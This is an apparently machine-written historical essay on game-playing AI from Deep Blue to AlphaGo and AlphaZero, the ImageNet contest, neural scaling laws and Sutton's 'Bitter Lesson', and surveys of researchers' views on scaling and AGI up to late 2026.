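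In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 moves to choose from each turn, so searching four moves ahead means examining 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, positions. Even ideal pruning leaves 124,999.

Programmers had no good way to score Go positions, which Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, call a bigger problem than the number of moves. All Go stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which one more stone can change. With ideal pruning, searching eight moves deep in Go means examining about 7.8 billion positions. That would take 39 seconds at the speed of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second.

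Michie noted that nobody had formally justified minimax with approximate scores, though it worked well in practice. He also called the scoring rule a way of smuggling human knowledge into the program, which didn't bother him. But because that knowledge was specific to chess, a chess program's scoring rule was useless for anything else.

### How the field received Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat Deep Blue in 1996 but lost the rematch in New York, which ended on 11 May 1997. Deep Blue won two games to Kasparov's one, with three draws. According to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), the result made front pages everywhere. Van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, recalls chess enthusiasts following every move by satellite television or over the internet.

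Deep Blue's win surprised specialists as well. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) admits that he had told his introductory AI class the year before that computers would not be able to challenge the best players for many years. Three days after the match, he was answering people who said that the win had no bearing on the future of AI. They usually argued that Deep Blue understood nothing and only searched blindly through millions of moves.

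McDermott thought this argument was faulty, because any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from parts that aren't intelligent, such as neurons. A grandmaster may unconsciously compare the board with 10,000 positions he has studied, and a computer that did the same would look just as blind. McDermott agreed that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent, but only because its abilities were so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He also wrote that there were "no big breakthroughs on the horizon". He had badly underestimated progress in chess but gave no sign of expecting general intelligence any sooner.

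John McCarthy worried more about what the pursuit of victory had done to research. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) recalls the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, a reference to the fruit fly that geneticists study. He thought computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding flies for racing, which would have taught them something but mainly produced "very fast fruit flies".

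McCarthy listed the ideas that chess programmers had dropped. Early programs, like people, considered only promising moves. They sometimes discarded good ones, so around 1969 programmers began relying on computer power to examine every move. People also divide a position into parts and think about each part separately. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. A person would play almost as well as on a normal board, but a program of the usual kind couldn't search deeply. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computation, so that programmers would need better ideas to win.

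A draft by McCarthy (1989) had already made this complaint, describing chess programming as a sport and a business. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers lost interest in chess in the 1970s, when brute-force programs, which examine huge numbers of moves, started to win. Researchers had long derided brute force as a cop-out, according to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, a 2007 press release. Chess could also embarrass funders. In the 1970s McCarthy persuaded a DARPA programme manager that a student's chess program had taught them something about recognising complex patterns, but the manager asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support.

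Deep Blue made AI famous for a while but did little for its academic standing. Its builders received the $100,000 Fredkin Prize at the American AI association's conference that July, and Schaeffer (2001), a specialist in game programs, called computer games one of AI's important success stories. But AI's long slump in conference attendance and Turing Awards continued.

### The AI effect

In *Happy Deep Blue Day*, Davies (2006) uses the match to illustrate what people now call the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence as soon as a program has it. AI researchers joke that AI stands for "Almost Implemented".

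The habit is a bias if people drop a test only because a machine has passed it, but sometimes a machine's success does show that the test was bad. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, because playing that well would require general intelligence. After Deep Blue refuted this, Hofstadter concluded that chess needed less thought than he had supposed. He was right to change his mind, because Deep Blue obviously lacked general intelligence. McCarthy's complaint is even harder to dismiss as moving the goalposts, since he made it eight years before the match.

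The choice of Go as the next test looks more like bias. According to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (July 1997), a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". The main evidence was that Go programs were weak and good players relied on intuition, but people had once said much the same of chess. ChessBase's 2002 commentary *Forget chess* made this comparison and predicted that brute force would probably win at Go before anyone learned to simulate intuition. When a program did beat a champion in 2016, few people treated it as the arrival of human-level intelligence.

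For chess, then, I would call the AI effect mostly a fair correction, though many commentators gave a poor reason for it.

 Critics who objected to narrowness had identified something that researchers could test, by trying the same method on other problems.

### From random games to AlphaGo

Around 2005, Go programmers found a way to avoid scoring positions directly. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays each position out to the end many times, choosing random moves for both sides, and uses the fraction of wins as the score. If random games end in a win 73% of the time after move A and 54% of the time after move B, A looks better. The program searches most deeply after the moves that are doing well, but also tests some moves it has rarely tried.

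Schaeffer and colleagues describe how their program Fuego used this method in August 2009 to beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, on a 9-by-9 board. By 2014 another program, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional on the full board, but only with a head start of four stones.

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added trained neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a "policy network" was trained on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict an expert's next move. The network was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

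The researchers also trained a "value network" to estimate who would win from a given position. When they trained it on many positions from the same human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate positions. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

During a game, AlphaGo records the average result *Q* of each move *a* and the number of times *N* it has tried it. It also has the probability *P* that the policy network gave the move. At each step of a simulated game it picks the move with the highest value of

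*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) / (1 + *N*(*a*))

where *c* sets how much it explores. For example, let *c* be 1, and suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.4 and move B 0.1. AlphaGo starts with A. After four tries, A's bonus has fallen to 0.4/5 = 0.08, which is less than B's 0.1, so the program switches to B unless A has been getting better results.

When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick play-out to the end of the game. It uses this score to update *Q* for every move that led there. Once the simulations are finished, it plays the move it has tried most often. The policy network limits how many moves AlphaGo considers, and the value network limits how far ahead it has to look. Against its first professional opponent, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

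Silver and colleagues also found that the search worked better with the policy network trained only to imitate people than with the stronger one that had improved through self-play. They suggest this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

### Learning without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. A single network supplied both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win, and it started by playing almost at random. Looking ahead with tree search usually produced better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search produced and the winner of each game. Each improved network then made the next round of search stronger.

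Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied this method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. Critics objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In 2018, DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match under conditions that addressed some of these objections. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

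The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. "General" here means good at three board games whose rules the programmers supplied. This still answers part of the objection to Deep Blue, whose scoring rules worked only for chess. AlphaZero also searched much more selectively than Deep Blue, as McCarthy had wanted, but it saved little computation because it ran every position through a large neural network on special chips.

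The main matches against people were:

| Date | Program and opponent | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue v. Garry Kasparov, world chess champion | 2 wins, 1 loss, 3 draws |
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo v. Fan Hui, European Go champion | 5–0 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of the previous decade | 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo v. Ke Jie, top-ranked Go player | 3–0 |

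### What people had forecast for Go

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a victory over a Go professional was "at least a decade away". In *AlphaGo*, a post for the public, Silver and Hassabis (2016) attributed this view to "experts", and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* repeated the ten-year figure just before the Lee Sedol match. This forecast became the standard evidence that AI was moving faster than experts expected.

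The evidence for the claim is weak. Silver and colleagues cite three works, two of which date from 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of "at least a decade" would have been correct. The third is a 2014 WIRED article, *The Mystery of Go*, whose writer asked Rémi Coulom, the programmer of Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a head start. Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he didn't like to make predictions.

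| Date | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Years until Lee Sedol lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go fan | A hundred years, maybe longer | 19 |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer | About ten years | 9 |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | "Maybe ten years" | 2 |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues, three specialists in game programs | "Eventually" | 2 |
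| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | About a decade, if programs kept improving at the same rate | 2 |

Each row except the fourth represents one person. Hut's estimate, which he gave to The New York Times, is the longest and the most quoted, but he was an astronomer who liked the game. Nobody seems to have polled Go programmers, so we don't know whether Coulom was typical. The WIRED writer thought even ten years might be too optimistic, and some Go players doubted that a computer would ever win.

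Hsu got the date about right but was wrong about the method. He expected a faster version of Deep Blue's method to win and doubted that Monte Carlo search would play a significant role. Coulom and Bostrom were more reasonable about the method but didn't foresee a sudden change in the rate of progress. A reader of a blog that quoted the WIRED article asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with trial-and-error learning, but didn't expect them to match the best programs.

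By 2015 two groups had published neural networks that chose Go moves without any search and won 11% or 12% of their games against established programs. A forecaster who had noticed these results could have revised a 2014 estimate before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Coulom's estimate was off by about eight years, but it was nearly two years old when Lee lost.

### The public and the specialists

AlphaGo had its clearest effects on governments. Two days after the Lee Sedol match ended, South Korea announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years, and its president said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock". In July 2017 China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told a *New York Times* reporter that Lee's defeat had deeply affected politicians there. But China had already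 made AI a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, before AlphaGo had played a professional. The match probably added urgency more than it changed the direction of policy.

An effect on students is harder to find. Stanford's course on neural networks for image recognition had 150 students in 2015, 330 in 2016 and 750 in 2017, according to Andrej Karpathy, who helped design it. The 2016 class began in early January, weeks before DeepMind announced its victory over Fan Hui, so AlphaGo can't have caused the first jump. Enrolment grew at almost the same rate the following year. This is only one course, but it suggests that students were already moving into deep learning.

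Researchers disagreed about what AlphaGo meant for general intelligence. Silver and colleagues wrote that it offered hope of human-level performance in other areas that had seemed intractable. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained before human-level AI, unlike Deep Blue and robotic cars. In March, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, responded to an online claim that AlphaGo showed "true AI" needed no big new breakthroughs, calling it completely wrong. He argued that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, without being told the right answer, and that researchers didn't yet know how to make machines do this.

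Neither statement shows what most researchers thought. Yudkowsky had worried about fast progress for years, and LeCun ran a rival laboratory that was also working on Go. AI Impacts surveyed researchers a few months after the Lee Sedol match, but nobody had asked the same people the same questions before it. AlphaGo proved some forecasts about Go wrong, but we can't tell from this evidence whether it shortened the typical researcher's timeline for general intelligence.

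Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" uses chess and Go to argue that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

### Search in language models

Early language models answered one word at a time without exploring alternatives. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by trial and error to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its results on mathematics problems improved when OpenAI let it use more computation on each answer. A system can also use extra computation in simpler ways, such as writing a hundred answers to the same problem and picking the most common one, or keeping the one that passes a check.

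DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, was much closer to AlphaZero. It searched for mathematical proofs by combining a language model with AlphaZero's training method, and a program checked whether each step was valid. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

Most questions have no such checker, and there are far more ways to continue a sentence than legal moves in Go. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its R1 model and reported in January 2025 that it had struggled to train a good enough value network. It relied instead on trial-and-error learning. R1 learned to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again within a single stretch of text, so it can explore alternatives without a separate program that builds and scores a tree.

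## What larger models and more data changed

Image-recognition programs can't make their own training examples, as game programs can by playing against themselves, so people have to collect and label photographs for them. In 2009 Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, a photograph collection far larger than earlier ones. By 2014 the annual contest they based on it had made neural networks the standard method in image recognition. Researchers have argued ever since about how much progress bigger networks and more data can bring.

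### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet grew to about 14 million photographs, sorted by nouns from a dictionary database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers took the pictures from Flickr and search engines and paid people over the internet to check the labels. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs, compared with 20 categories and about 20,000 photographs in the best-known earlier contest.

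Each test photograph has one correct label, such as "banana". A program may guess five labels, and it makes an error if none is correct. Five guesses are fairer than one because a photograph labeled "banana" may also show a bowl and a table.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. It had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. That lead of nearly ten points was about four times the 2.4-point fall in the winning error between 2010 and 2011. The team reached the 15.3% error rate often quoted in popular accounts only by adding training photographs from the wider ImageNet collection.

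AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small grids of weights across the image and uses the same weights at every position, so a network that learns to detect a patch of fur in one corner can detect it anywhere. Later layers combine these local patterns into larger ones. Yann LeCun's digit readers worked the same way in the 1990s, but the best known had about 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had 60 million.

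A network that large can memorise a small set of photographs and then fail on new ones, which is why the labelled data mattered. Even with 1.2 million photographs, AlexNet had about 50 weights for each one. The team therefore also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies, and used dropout, a new technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular others.

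Training also repeats the same multiplications and additions an enormous number of times. A graphics processor can do many of them at once because it was built to calculate many pixels of a video game together. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in five or six days. A much slower machine would have made it hard to try different designs.

### How quickly computer-vision researchers changed methods

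Before 2012, most contestants in the ImageNet competition used hand-designed features. Programmers chose what to measure, such as the direction of edges in each small patch of the image, and a standard method such as a support vector machine learned to assign labels from those measurements. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep-learning model in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. The vast majority of the 24 teams in 2013 used convolutional networks, as did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014.

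| Year | Winner | Main method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Convolutional network | 2.25% |

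According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person makes about 5% errors on this task, so ResNet was the first winner of the contest to do better. The human figure rests mostly on one volunteer, and many of the categories were dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart. The comparison doesn't show that programs could see as well as people by 2015.

Contest entries probably exaggerate how fast the whole field moved, because teams copy last year's winner and researchers with a different method may stay away. The change was also less complete in harder tasks. In 2013 Russakovsky and colleagues also ran a contest in finding every object in a picture. The winner still relied mainly on hand-designed colour measurements and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results.

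Still, mainstream opinion of neural networks did reverse after the 2012 contest. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until then, and LeCun's withdrawn conference paper earlier that year fits their account. The contest persuaded people who had been unmoved by earlier successes, such as cheque reading. All the entrants trained on the same photographs and the organisers kept the test labels secret, so a referee who disliked neural networks couldn't easily dismiss the result.

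### Scaling laws

Training a language model does not require hand labelling, because the right answer at each point is the next word in the text. A laboratory can therefore train on as much text as it can collect and afford to process.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a study called "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that is always certain and right has a loss of zero, and one that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3. As long as data and training time were not the limit, the loss closely followed

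*L*(*N*) = (*N*_c/*N*)^*α*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary), *N*_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³, and *α* is about 0.076. If a laboratory makes the model ten times larger, *N*_c cancels out and the new loss divided by the old one is

*L*(10*N*)/*L*(*N*) = 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84

Each tenfold increase therefore cuts the loss by about 16%. The formula gives the following values, where the last column turns the loss back into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the right word:

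| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that a model's loss falls as a power of its parameter count, with an exponent of 0.076, so halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Optimists and sceptics can both cite the formula, because it describes improvement that is very regular but very expensive. Companies could use it to estimate from small, cheap models what a large one would gain before paying for it. OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, a few months later.

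The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that people treat scaling laws as a property of the universe. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes a talk in which he called them "empirical observations, like Moore's Law". He is right, because the formula summarises past experiments. It can't hold for ever, since it implies that a large enough model would have almost no loss. A writer often has several good ways to continue, so no amount of knowledge would be enough to predict every next word.

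Kaplan's group had concluded that a laboratory with ten times the computation should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this after training more than 400 models. They found that model size and text should grow equally, by a little over three times each. Kaplan's group had not matched the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the model smaller as training goes on, to the length of each run. This made extra text look less useful than it was.

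DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion words and word fragments. Its predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion words and fragments. The two took roughly the same computation to train, but Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on a broad set of exam-style tests, compared with 60% for Gopher. Most large models of the time had therefore been too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Laboratories would now need much more good text, which made its supply a more urgent problem.

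### Why a lower loss doesn't reveal which abilities will appear

The loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower it by learning more place names, grammar or arithmetic, and the formula doesn't show which. Long multiplication is such a tiny part of ordinary text that a model could learn it with hardly any effect on the average.

Scoring adds another difficulty, because it can make steady improvement look sudden. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities "emergent". A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and larger models raise the chance of getting each digit right from 60% to 80% to 95%. If the digits are independent, the chance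 of getting the whole answer right goes from 0.6% to 11% to 60%.

Schaeffer's group had a good explanation for many sudden jumps. That explanation is less helpful for predicting when a model will become useful, because an accountant can't use a ten-digit figure with one wrong digit. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation, but that some abilities were still hard to predict. Researchers can therefore fully accept the scaling laws and still expect very different timelines.

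### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

A year before Kaplan's study, Richard Sutton had already given a general argument for scaling. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern in four steps:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do.
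3. Later it stops helping, and even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, in which case building in expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve performance. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes, and general methods can use it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers had preferred the methods that proved less successful.

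Sutton's history is broadly right, but he chose his four cases after the winners were known, and "the long run" has no fixed length. A student with three years of funding may be right to build knowledge into a system even if it will be obsolete in ten. Researchers also can't tell from the lesson which general method to scale. Perceptrons and random-move Go programs were general too, and more computation alone would not have turned either into AlexNet or AlphaGo.

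Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the human knowledge had moved rather than disappeared. People designed the sliding grids of a convolutional network because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the network and the training method for each problem, and their knowledge goes into the labels. Where they leave something out, he wrote, the network performs worse. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, an error no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

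Brooks's other objections concerned the resources that AI methods used. Children learn many concepts from a few examples, while networks needed millions. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. Training was becoming too expensive for even large university departments, and chips were improving more slowly than before. Brooks wanted researchers to count all the resources a method uses, including human ingenuity.

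Google researchers tested something close to Sutton's first point in 2020. They built an image network with much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks have. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million photographs, but slightly better when trained on 300 million. So data can replace this kind of human knowledge, as Sutton expected, but it took over 200 times as much data.

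Brooks was right about university budgets and right that chips were improving more slowly. Computation kept growing anyway, because companies bought many more chips and designed special ones. Much of this growth happened because investors were willing to pay far more for each model, which partly undermines Sutton's explanation, since he had expected cheap computation to arrive whatever AI researchers did.

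Sutton has doubts about large language models, although people often cite his essay in support of them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that such models imitate what people write, have no real goal, and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. He agreed that they use massive computation, but they also depend on the huge store of human knowledge in their training text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. On this view, language models could become another example of step 3. His objection applies less well to recent systems that are also trained by trial and error, although they too start from human text.

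### What researchers believed about scaling

Sutton and Brooks are two famous people with strong opinions, but *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed hundreds of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each one. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Of the 480 people who completed it, the analysis covers the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences and journals. These 327 were about 5% of everyone eligible.

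| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on scores in standard tests | 88% | 65% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

The 30-point gap in the top row was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of large models didn't reflect what researchers thought. Misjudging what the field believes can directly affect academic standing. A student who wrongly thinks that half the field has faith in scaling may avoid studying grammar for fear that referees won't value it.

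The 17% figure is easy to misread because the statement is so strong. Someone who thought that scaling would solve nine out of ten important problems would have to disagree with it. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, and half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems. Many respondents evidently thought that scaling worked well but wouldn't be enough.

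The sample was also biased. Americans made up 58% of respondents but about 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Neither bias obviously explains why so few respondents supported scaling, and Americans were more inclined than Europeans to think that language models could understand language.

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers, about two-thirds of them academics, between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). The interviewees described a cycle in which many people quickly apply an important new method to one task after another. Once the easy results run out, others study the method's flaws or look for something different, until someone finds the next method. Statistical models displaced hand-written rules in this way in the 1990s and early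 2000s, and neural networks later displaced many of the statistical models.

Most interviewees gave low status to quick applications, even though these often got the most citations. Their opinion of scaling depended on whether they put it in that category. Some thought it was a reliable method that anyone with enough processors could use. A minority gave scaling higher status because they thought that large models showed surprising new behaviour and that outsiders underestimated the engineering.

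Several interviewees also worried that everyone had crowded into deep learning. One said that if you try to break the paradigm, "you're gonna get bad reviews, and that's fatal these days". Neural-network researchers had made almost the same complaint around 2010. Twenty-six interviewees are too few to establish how common such reviews are, but their accounts show that the success of neural networks had given researchers who used other methods reason to feel like outsiders. Gururaja and colleagues heard of linguists who had left the field because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning.

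AAAI (2025), the American AI association, ran the most quoted survey on scaling and AGI for its report on the future of AI research. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

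Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group. They could choose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and only 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the 76% very likely comes from fewer than 475 people, those who chose to answer the questions on AGI. The figure also doesn't show when they expected AGI. A respondent could think that scaling alone would fail but still expect someone to find the missing idea soon and AGI to arrive in ten years.

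The answers on reasoning fit the same pattern. In the AAAI survey, nearly 62% of respondents thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. They had watched neural networks outperform other methods for more than a decade and still didn't fully accept Sutton's lesson. Both surveys predate the models of 2026, so respondents may have changed their minds since.

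### Who changed their minds in public, and why

Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought so. Two days later he wrote that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

He gave several reasons in interviews that spring. The largest language models had perhaps one trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, but GPT-4 held far more factual knowledge than any person. He concluded that back-propagation might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain does. He was also struck that many copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by combining the changes to their weights, whereas people have to share knowledge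 slowly in words. A Google model had also explained why jokes were funny, which he had long thought would be a sign of real understanding.

The first two reasons are about how efficiently machines might learn once they can think well in general, and don't show that machines will soon think that well. GPT-4's knowledge of facts is also weak evidence that it learns better than a brain, because it had read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. But the jokes were new evidence about ability, and they contradicted one of his expectations.

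Hinton's case also suggests that technical successes did not always shorten researchers' forecasts. AlexNet, which his laboratory produced, vindicated his method by winning the ImageNet contest, but by his own account he still thought long afterward that human-level AI was decades away. He shortened his timeline ten years after the contest, in response to AI systems that could converse fluently.

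Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier. His reason was that machines could pass for people in conversation sooner than he had expected. In July he told a United States Senate committee that he and other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come within a few years or decades.

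Douglas Hofstadter, who had revised his view of chess after Deep Blue, said in 2023 that he had been wrong to think that machines as intelligent as people were very far off.

Such statements changed what a respectable academic could say. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the ethics and safety chapter of the AAAI report, write that AI researchers had learned from the AI winters to avoid speculating about the future, but that a good number of leading academics had recently broken with this habit by signing statements such as the pause letter. They add that five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system with a sentence asking it to sound like a wise and peaceful person.

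LeCun, who had worked on the same methods as Hinton and Bengio for decades, drew a different conclusion from the same models. He has argued since ChatGPT appeared that larger language models will not lead to human-level AI, and Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) shows that he still held this view in January 2026. As he did after AlphaGo, he stresses learning by observing the world, for which he considers text a poor substitute. He thinks human-level AI is possible, but only with a different design.

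Marcus was always skeptical of scaling, so he had less to revise. His main complaint is that language models are unreliable, and in his 2025 talk he said he had heard for 25 years that a little more data would fix the problem.

These five people are a poor sample of the profession, because journalists sought them out for having strong views. But they show that experts can draw different conclusions from the same system. Hinton and Bengio had expected fluent language to be hard, so they took it as evidence of general intelligence. LeCun thought fluent language was a poor guide to general intelligence, much as McDermott had thought chess was.

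### The scaling dispute in late 2026

By 2026 some of the people who had done most to scale up neural networks were saying scaling was no longer enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". Several researchers had left the largest companies to try other designs. But Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working. Semafor described LeCun's view as more or less the consensus, though it cited no survey.

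In early 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bet that someone would find a new architecture as big an improvement as the transformer, the design behind current language models. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a retreat and a sign that insiders were losing faith. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports a talk at Stanford in which Altman defended scaling and called betting against it "quite misguided". He said a whole generation of researchers had held the field back because they were too sure of what scaling couldn't do.

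Altman's two statements are compatible, since a company can expect larger models to keep improving and also expect a better design to help more. Altman sells language models, so he has an interest in saying that they will improve, and Marcus has spent years publicly predicting that scaling will disappoint. Altman himself admitted that language models seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement.

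Marcus writes that scaling would not lead to AGI "and it hasn't", which is true on his own demanding definition but doesn't prove that scaling never will. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that he was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, though this was a personal judgment rather than a measurement. He expected to have AGI within a couple of years for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

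Results in mathematics are better evidence, because a proof is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of scaling. Altman said at Stanford that an OpenAI model had recently disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had long been unable to settle. On 26 November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made a much bigger claim in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. His account is brief and secondhand. If mathematicians confirm that the code proves the hypothesis, it will be hard to maintain that language models only repeat what people have already written.

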